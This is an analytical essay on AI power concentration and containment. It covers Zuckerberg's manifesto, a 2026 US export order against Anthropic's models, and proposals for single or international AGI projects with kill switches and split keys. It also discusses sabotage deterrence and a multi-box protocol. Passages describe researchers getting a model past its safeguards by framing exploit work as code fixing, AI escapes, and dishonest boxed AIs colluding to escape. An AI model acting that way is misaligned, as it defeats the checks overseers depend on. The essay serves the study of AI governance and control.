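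Critics replied that the argument suits Meta's position. The Week's *Meta*, a digest of press reactions, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who said that Meta has no all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. It also quotes Adam Thierer, who defended the essay in National Review and found its optimism refreshing. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* reports that Meta had spent the past year or so moving towards models it could keep proprietary and charge for, although it released a new open-weight model on the day of the essay. A company that is behind loses less by giving its models away, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same.

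This is a good reason to check Zuckerberg's claims, but it doesn't refute them. Forethought has no model to sell and is also worried about concentration of power.

A more serious objection is that Zuckerberg's essay pays too little attention to whether anyone can control these systems. Platformer criticises it for trying to turn AI safety into a question of who has power. Zuckerberg argues that developers will have solved alignment if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents. That doesn't follow, because a deceptive system would also behave well in everyday use. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects both a monopoly and superintelligence for everyone. Fortune (2026) quotes his call for governments to pause advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control.

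### The June 2026 export controls

A government can also cut people off from AI that a company wants to sell them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including those who worked at Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone from both models but kept its other models available.

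According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, explains in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that Fable refused to review code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to fix the code. She thinks no one could remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing code.

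These accounts come from the company and an expert it consulted. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the two sides also worked on risks they have not disclosed, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the order was reasonable.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

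Rivals made the cut-off much less harmful. Forty-two security leaders signed an open letter against the order that named GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi as having comparable abilities. They cited these models to argue that the controls were pointless, but the same models also gave Anthropic's customers alternatives. If one project had supplied everyone with a single model, the same order would have left those customers without any model.

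But the American companies were all subject to pressure from the same government. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. Among the models in the letter, only Kimi was clearly beyond the government's reach, because its developer is Chinese and anyone can download its files. Having several companies under one government therefore protects people fairly well from an abusive company, but much less well from an abusive government.

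They still provide some protection. Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived and publicly disputed the evidence. A project inside the government could have withdrawn its model without telling anyone why. The order may also have been a legitimate check on a powerful company that had made a mistake. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

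The effect on other countries is worrying partly because it was unintended. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the United States acted for domestic reasons and cut off its allies without seriously considering them. Leicht thinks that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and American policy remains this unpredictable, a country must either own a frontier system or be at the mercy of those who do. Leicht has been sceptical of both assumptions but sees growing evidence for them.

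### Competition that ends in one winner

Having many projects now may not prevent a monopoly later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead can grow even if the follower is on the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a project three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's output. If the growth rate keeps rising, that fraction shrinks.

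The table compares two leaders, each three months ahead of its follower. In the exponential case, output doubles every year. In the accelerating case, output doubles whenever the time left until a fixed date halves. Physical limits would stop this accelerating growth before that date.

| Time left for the leader | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
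| 24 months | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 4 times |

Zuckerberg accepts that something similar could happen, since a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A laboratory with 2 per cent of the world's computing power would then have about twice the effective capacity of everyone else combined. He proposes that companies like Meta build enough capacity to keep up with self-improving AI while using most of it for people's own goals. This might work if several laboratories reached self-improvement at about the same time, but it gives each of them a reason to use more of its capacity for self-improvement than the others do.

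Forethought also takes this risk seriously but thinks governments could reduce it to a very low level. They could require the leader to accept outside oversight and to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also limit how far ahead it gets by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Governments would have to impose these requirements before the leader is strong enough to refuse them.

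Forethought is less worried that rising costs will leave room for only one project. If powerful AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Competition law also discourages monopolies. High costs could still leave only two or three projects, which would find it easier to act together against everyone else than ten would.

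### Whether limits would hold

If a single project emerged, the law could limit what its keepers may do with it, for instance by barring the project from investing in media companies or lobbying, and by requiring it to let many other companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought thinks such limits would help but would be less dependable than competition. A company with rivals has to keep selling or it will fail, while a monopolist that shares its models because of a rule can stop if the rule changes.

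Meta's governance is a small example of the problem. Meta says it is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls the company's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The directors can still resign in protest or embarrass him, which may be enough to restrain him in a company that depends on employees, customers and courts, but would have much less effect in a project that depended on nobody.

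Legal limits work because leaders need the cooperation of an enormous number of people to govern. An American president commands enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country but still can't ignore the courts at will. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world, which is encouraging evidence that people can hold a dangerous monopoly with some restraint. But AI could replace officials and soldiers in jobs that bombs can't do, such as collecting taxes and guarding prisons. If that happened, a court might order the people controlling the AI to stop, but nobody would be left to enforce the order.

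Dividing control in advance is more promising than relying on a court afterwards. For example, one institution could own the data centre while another held the cryptographic keys needed to run the model. Using the AI would then require both institutions, and either could stop it. This would guard well against a sudden decision by one person. It would be weaker against a slow build-up of power, in which the institutions approve a long series of useful requests that each favour the same group. It could also fail if one institution gained enough use of the AI to hack or manipulate the other.

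Developers could also train the AI to refuse illegal orders, as the officers in Moscow did. This protection would spread as AI took over more jobs, which is also when other limits would be weakening. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, and developers often keep versions with fewer safeguards for testing or trusted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The project would have to guard against its own leaders removing the refusals as carefully as it guarded against thieves stealing the model's files.

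Legal limits would probably bind a project while it still needed outsiders for money, electricity and staff. Once the project had overwhelming power, they would work only if its leaders chose to obey them or the AI refused to help break them. Anyone who relies on such limits needs a way to keep the project from gaining that much power, or strong evidence that the AI would keep refusing.

### Forethought's verdict

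Forethought's firmest conclusion was that nobody should be confident that merging the Western projects would be good. It thought a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it was very uncertain about this. It had seen no design that came close to ensuring that a very powerful project would respect its limits. It also doubted that a merger would do much to prevent an AI takeover, since China would probably respond by speeding up its own AI development.

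The paper lists several ways it could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow a race between separate companies, or only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft. Somebody might also find a reliable way to limit the power of a single project.

Whether a merger is worth the risk also depends heavily on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and say that many others put it higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover would otherwise be 8 per cent, the merger lowers it by only 2 points, which doesn't make up for the added risk of dictatorship. At 60 per cent, the merger lowers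 it by 15 points, which more than makes up for that risk.

Forethought thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters much more than choosing between one project and several. Unfortunately, a good version of either depends heavily on the same government, which would have to run one project or regulate several competently. A government that couldn't be trusted to do one of these jobs would be a poor choice for the other.

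## Could one project be set up without provoking its rivals?

Even if a competent government backed a single project, other countries would have to join it, tolerate it or lose to it, and some of them have nuclear weapons. The proposed designs differ mainly in which countries they include and what they offer the others or threaten them with.

### The main designs

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, comes closest to the old idea of one AI in a box. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would run a highly secure facility together, share the benefits and ban all other work on advanced AI, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal leaves aside the hardest parts, which are how governments would agree on the ban and how they would enforce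 it.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a project run by the US government alone less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The project's data centres would be air-gapped. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each larger training run and each new use of a model inside the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case at every stage and could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted it.

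Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so the model couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. A clear rule like this might have helped OpenAI in September 2026, when staff were unsure whether a run was meant to have stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause.

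Other people call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase and suggests comparing their value with a method that businesses use to analyse competition. The differences matter a great deal here:

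- Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging the frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project.
- Chatham House describes the idea of a shared institution for research on AI safety.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* would give Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models.
- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", which could use their strong data protection and rule of law to act as trusted brokers. It cites Airbus as a precedent as well as CERN.

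Only Brundage's version of a CERN for AI would reduce the number of frontier projects. A safety institute would leave the number unchanged, and a European or bridge-power developer would add a competitor. Supporters of the idea may therefore favor or oppose a monopoly.

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. It borrows from Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The new project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more existing companies to build the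 AI.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them, and 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

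The voting rule may not restrain the United States much, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the American 52 per cent would become 67.5 per cent of the vote, just over two-thirds. The other rule, that six of the nine founders must agree, would then be the only real check. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves that rule out.

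MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The model's weights would be encrypted so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Shamir's Secret Sharing can do this by encoding the key as a point on a curve. Each founder knows a different point, and any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve, while five reveal nothing about the key.

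The plan is vulnerable because the project has to decrypt the model to run it. A government that seized a working data centre might find the weights already unlocked, so the other founders would have to use the kill switches in time. MacAskill also doubts the United States would accept these switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

| | MAGIC | US project | MacAskill's project |
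|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | States that sign up | The United States | Nine founders, with others invited |
| **Control** | Member states together | The president and an expert board | Mostly the United States, with limits on major decisions |
| **Security** | One highly secure facility | Air-gapped data centres | Data centres in several countries, with split keys and kill switches |
| **Other developers** | Banned from advanced AI | Possibly cut off from the computing power they need | Allowed to train large models only with permission |

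Forethought's earlier analysis concluded against merging the Western projects. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, partly because other countries could stop the United States from using it to establish a dictatorship. But he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly small effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

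### Why a national project could lead to war

A national project would be the easiest to start, because it needs no foreign agreement. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner supports racing, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

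In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect themselves. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, because the leading country would have to get past three barriers.

If one country is about to become able to disarm all the others, its nuclear-armed rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. They might hold back if they didn't understand the danger, but then they wouldn't be racing and the leader would have no reason to hurry. They might also hold back if they didn't know about the project, but keeping it secret would be very difficult because it would need so much construction and electricity. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but the race would then be too close for anyone to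 spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the model have more reason to attack.

The other two barriers are loss of control and the concentration of power at home. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. To take an invented figure, if a country had a 70 per cent chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all three would be 34 per cent.

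Strict containment could increase the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security measures tend to concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it. Outsiders can also learn very little about what the owners of a sealed facility are doing. Even if the owners intend to use the AI only for medical questions, a rival government can't confirm that from satellite photographs.

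Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly warn that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They also question whether the country would use a lead to work on safety, because they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment. That may be slightly too harsh, since the administration got six companies to agree to safety audits in September 2026. But Aschenbrenner's plan still depends on leaders who would slow down just as victory seemed close.

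### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would stop a national project before it finished. It describes the likely American version as a desert compound that would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack, and says many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

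The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Sabotaging such a project is much easier than protecting it, so any state that seeks a monopoly should expect others to disable its project, which makes the attempt pointless.

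States could do this in increasingly aggressive ways:

| Type of action | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the developers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

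Burying a data centre would protect it from some missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Inspections would help rivals tell whether a data centre was being used to pursue superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

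The theory has several weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the threat of attack would then become believable only when little time was left to carry it out.

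A state would also struggle to know when to attack a rival's project. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after a launch, which is fairly obvious, but AI improves gradually inside buildings full of identical chips. In July 2026, OpenAI took eleven days to raise the alarm about what its own models were doing, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. A state that waited for strong evidence might act too late, but acting sooner might mean attacking an ordinary commercial project.

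Another difficulty is that covert sabotage works best when the victim doesn't recognise it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs good cover. But a developer that blames its own engineers for a failed run won't be deterred from trying again. Sabotage also leaves the researchers and their knowledge intact. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges but only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

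These objections make MAIM an unreliable way to prevent a monopoly, but attempting one could still provoke an attack. A project's leaders couldn't count on their rivals to accept the objections, and even a modest chance of a missile attack is a serious reason not to start. Sabotage could also damage the project's containment. An attacker that corrupts monitoring software or disables a network barrier may release the AI it was trying to stop.

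### Whether rivals would hold back

Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid both war and a race because they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. Their illustration gives a state these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
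|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the state, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival won't race. If it is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner of a race to face war, loss of control or dictatorship. A leader who believes that his engineers have solved alignment and that his rivals won't dare to attack would set it much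 higher.

They give an example of how fear alone could start a race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision, even if American engineers had made no progress on safety.

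*The Manhattan Trap* is most dated in its claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That claim assumed a separate government project using the largest data centres. In 2026, companies train their most capable models in the same kind of data centres that serve their customers, and they sell the public access to those models. The paper acknowledges that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

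Whether the United States can avoid a race also depends on whether it is already in one. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The American government has also loosened its export controls to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which it would hardly do in an all-out race. Much of the talk about a race comes from American companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China could have a hidden project. But if it doesn't, a national American project would give it a strong reason to start one.

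### What a monopoly would have to control

Even if nobody attacked it, a project would keep its monopoly only while it could stop everyone else. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Most of them had no chance of success, but a single successful rival would end the monopoly.

A government could start by using the law to restrict domestic rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets an American president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could use it to claim the computing power that frontier training needs, which would in effect ban such training outside the project. Whether the courts or Congress would allow this is uncertain.

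Chips are the obvious thing to control abroad. MacAskill's draft treaty would let member countries buy the most advanced ones, but members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Doing that many operations would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over nine months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Countries that refused the limit would lose access to AI-related trade, and those that kept to it would get a share of the profits.

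Such a limit would become less effective as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years about 1,200 chips could do the work of 100,000. Governments can probably find 100,000 chips in one place, but 1,200 are much easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues consider this a basic problem for any long-lasting restriction on superintelligence. The project could lower the limit, but it would then have to watch far more companies and universities.

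Inspectors would have a harder job than they do with nuclear weapons. They can test whether uranium is enriched beyond what a power station needs, but forbidden computations leave no physical trace in a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends research on chips with built-in enforcement of the rules, such as chips that will not run without a current licence or cannot be connected to a large cluster. According to one proposal, good prototypes would take an estimated 18 months of concerted work. Even if the prototypes worked, the millions of chips already in use would lack these features.

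Inspectors would also have to be quick. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A country that had stockpiled chips could therefore build a working rival data centre in less time than governments usually take to agree on sanctions.

No one can withdraw the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a new monopoly would cover only future systems. Its competitors could start from a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a few months behind the best public systems. A limit on training compute would need to count the compute already used to train that model, or developers could get around the limit by improving the model in small steps. Controlling chips would still help, because the largest open models need dozens of specialised chips to run. The project would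 also have to stay far enough ahead of open models that they didn't matter, which would pressure it to keep advancing.

MacAskill would deal with this by funding training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but thinks a large lead would let the project pause and resume when it needed to. This is a considerable gamble, because the project would certainly speed up development at first, while the slower, safer period would come later and depend on its leaders' restraint.

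Intelsat is a discouraging precedent for a monopoly. It grew to include most of the world's countries, but the Soviet Union and its allies founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. MacAskill hopes to persuade China to join his project, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group for that reason. If China refused, it would face a coalition that controlled most of the chip supply and openly planned to build superintelligence first. Having nine countries in the project instead of one would do little to reassure China.

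Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, but the United States wanted inspections in place before it did. A joint AI project would face the same problem, because the leading developers would have to hand over their best models before they knew whether other countries had really stopped developing their own.

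### Pressure to open the box

Suppose a project solved all these problems and built a contained superintelligence. Its owners would then have strong reasons to relax the containment.

A contained AI would probably be hard to fund. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Investors who wanted a 10 per cent annual return on that sum would need $100 billion a year in profit, and an AI that answers a few questions for its keepers would be unlikely to earn it. MacAskill's project would instead sell access to its models and share the profits with members and with countries that stay out of the race. The project would need this revenue to protect its monopoly, because the payments would help keep other countries from competing.

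Deploying a model would be a major decision, which the United States couldn't make without other founders' support. That protects the founders from each other, but their votes would be a weak safeguard against releasing a new model too soon if it could earn every member billions.

War would be a stronger pressure. An AI that could locate enemy submarines or break into an enemy's power grid would be useful only if it received current intelligence and someone acted quickly on its answers. Each request would be a reason to add a connection or skip a review. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could refuse to give the model more access on technical safety grounds, but it would have no say over military strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy can't be fully separated, and that fear of an enemy could affect how much risk the board accepts.

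Hendrycks and colleagues compare two attitudes to risk from the history of nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be dead than Communist. Officials who take the same view of an AI race might accept a greater than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

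The Manhattan Project also shows that a project can outlast the reason for starting it. The Allies built the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no serious programme, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. Hastings-Woodhouse wants people outside the development teams to estimate rivals' progress, since the developers might exaggerate it to justify going faster. Such estimates would help only if the project's leaders were prepared to stop when the threat turned out to be small.

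Without rivals, these pressures would be weaker but wouldn't disappear. The project would still have investors, and patients would still want cures. Its leaders would also struggle to justify spending a trillion dollars on a machine that hardly anyone was allowed to use.

### A joint project after a treaty

Countries could agree to limit AI before they build anything together. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for this order, citing the agreements that protected the ozone layer. Governments signed a general convention in 1985, added binding controls two years later and strengthened them as the science improved. A joint AI project set up after such an agreement would be less provocative, because its members would already have stopped racing.

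Finke examines how such a treaty might end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, and asks what should allow them to relax the limit. One option is a global AI project, which could develop more powerful systems while everyone else stayed bound by the treaty. It could spend more on safety than competing companies do, and its members could continue to restrict the project.

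Finke gives this option a high rating for how easily everyone could tell whether the condition had been met. He gives it only a medium rating for showing that AI has become safe to develop, because creating an organisation doesn't solve alignment, and the project would still have to decide when to proceed. He gives it low ratings for precedent and for preserving national sovereignty. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing to join.

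He also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state, so governments might never create it, even if they had promised to. He recommends that the treaty set up an organisation to spend five years working out what would make further development safe, without requiring a global project.

If governments did create a single project, every major power might belong to it, and no outsider would be able to stop it. Its members would need to install the split keys and kill switches before the project built anything very capable, when each member could still refuse to take part.

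## What arrangements lie between one sealed system and an open race?

A single global project would need an agreement that no major government is close to signing, while in an open race each developer decides for itself how careful to be. Many arrangements lie between the two, because governments and companies can decide how tightly to contain AI systems separately from how many systems there are.

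| Arrangement | Number of systems | How tightly their operators hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed systems that judge one another | Many | Completely sealed until release |
| One trainer, many sellers | One base model, adapted by several companies | Tight at the trainer, looser at the sellers |
| Common containment rules | Unchanged | Air-gapped until safer connections exist |
| Widely owned companies | One or several | As tightly as the government requires |
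| Agreed pacing | Unchanged | Tighter as ability grows |
| Prohibition | No superintelligence | Unchanged for other AI |

### Boxes that judge one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes putting several very different superintelligences in separate boxes and letting them judge each other, while no human talks to any of them. Of the intermediate arrangements, this one is the most tightly sealed and also needs the most superintelligences.

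Each AI can only post to a shared record, where it can submit a proof that it is aligned, ask to change its own software or hardware, or report a hidden message in another AI's post. The other AIs vote on each item without seeing one another's votes. Correct votes raise an AI's reputation and wrong ones lower it. An AI caught hiding a message is shut down. An AI leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its proof.

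Humans can't tell which votes are correct, so the protocol relies on a "consistent group", the largest set of AIs that keep agreeing with one another. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students give the same answer and liars have to guess.

If two honest AIs make mistakes with probabilities *ε*<sub>1</sub> and *ε*<sub>2</sub>, they agree with probability 1 − *ε*<sub>1</sub> − *ε*<sub>2</sub> + 2*ε*<sub>1</sub>*ε*<sub>2</sub>. With error rates of 10 per cent, that is 82 per cent. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. The chance of failing to pick out the honest group is then at most

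*n*(*n* − 1)*e*<sup>−2*mγ*²</sup>

where *n* AIs have voted on *m* items and *γ* is the margin allowed for luck. With ten AIs and a margin of 0.15, a little over 200 items bring that chance below 1 per cent.

The scheme depends almost entirely on its assumption about dishonest pairs, which is hard to believe. Suppose six of the ten AIs approve everything, because each wants to get out and this is the easiest pattern for the others to match. They always agree without communicating, so they become the largest consistent group. Their majority then decides which proofs are valid, and the four honest AIs lose reputation for objecting. Today's models already share many mistakes, and Negozio leaves open how to make superintelligences different enough.

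Negozio also accepts that at least one escape is more likely with many boxes than with a single system. The protocol starts with AIs that are not yet aligned, so safety depends entirely on the boxes. If each of ten boxes had a 20 per cent chance of failing, like the careful project in the earlier invented example, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 89 per cent.

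If the protocol worked, it would reduce the risk of losing control. It would also stop the keepers from abusing the AIs and outsiders from misusing them, since nobody would get any answers. But for the same reason the AIs would be useless until the first release, and afterwards a superintelligence that no human had checked would be free. The protocol would also do nothing to prevent conflict between the AIs it releases. A more modest version, in which people ask the questions and other boxed AIs look for faults in the answers, would be useful much sooner, but it would give the keepers back the power to abuse the AIs.

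### One trainer and many sellers

Under another proposal, a single, closely watched project would train the underlying models for every Western company. The project would be allowed only to carry out the initial training, test the results for catastrophic risks and build the research agents it needed for that work. More than five companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses. Many countries organise electricity in a similar way, with one company running the grid and several competing to sell the power.

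Having one Western developer train the models and competing companies sell them would stop Western developers from racing each other to train larger models, and could reduce the number of dangerous systems they build. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers. The trainer couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying, so it would have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into political power. The race with China would continue, as would conflicts among customers who use AI against each other. How well the arrangement prevented misuse would depend on the sellers.

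The trainer's work is hard to separate from the sellers', though. Much of a modern model's ability comes from later training, which the sellers would do, so they might race at that stage instead. The trainer could forbid large improvements, but it would then have to inspect its customers' work. If the sellers held the model's files, thieves could steal them from more than five places. If the trainer kept the files and ran the models itself, it could watch every seller's business and cut off any seller's access.

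The trainer's staff would also have the strongest models before anyone else, including agents that can do AI research. A ban on using them for other purposes is the kind of legal limit that Forethought considered less dependable than competition. All the products would inherit any hidden loyalty or blind spot in the base model, so several brands would protect customers less than several independently trained systems would.

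### Common rules for every laboratory

Governments could leave the number of developers alone and require all of them to use better containment. In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked for this in an open letter, prompted by the summer's escapes. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives their three recommendations:

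- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, with an air gap as the starting point.
- Governments should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access, and to record containment failures.
- Developers should have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

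A rule that binds every developer removes one of the main reasons for refusing an air gap. Steven Adler doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone, but a company falls behind much less if its competitors face the same burden. In the invented example, replacing five hurried laboratories with five careful ones lowered the risk of an escape from 23 to 9.6 per cent. The register of failures might help almost as much, because developers could routinely learn from each other's reports, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's.

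Taken literally, the recommendation on air gaps would also affect products. The leading public models can all help with cyberattacks to some degree, and customers can't reach an air-gapped model over the internet. The rule would therefore either take those models off the market for a while or apply mainly to new models in testing. The international body is meant to solve this problem by approving safer connections, so the effect on products would depend heavily on how quickly it could approve them.

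CNA reports that the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act may be enough to regulate companies that sell in Europe, but it can't make American and Chinese laboratories follow a common standard for everything they test at home.

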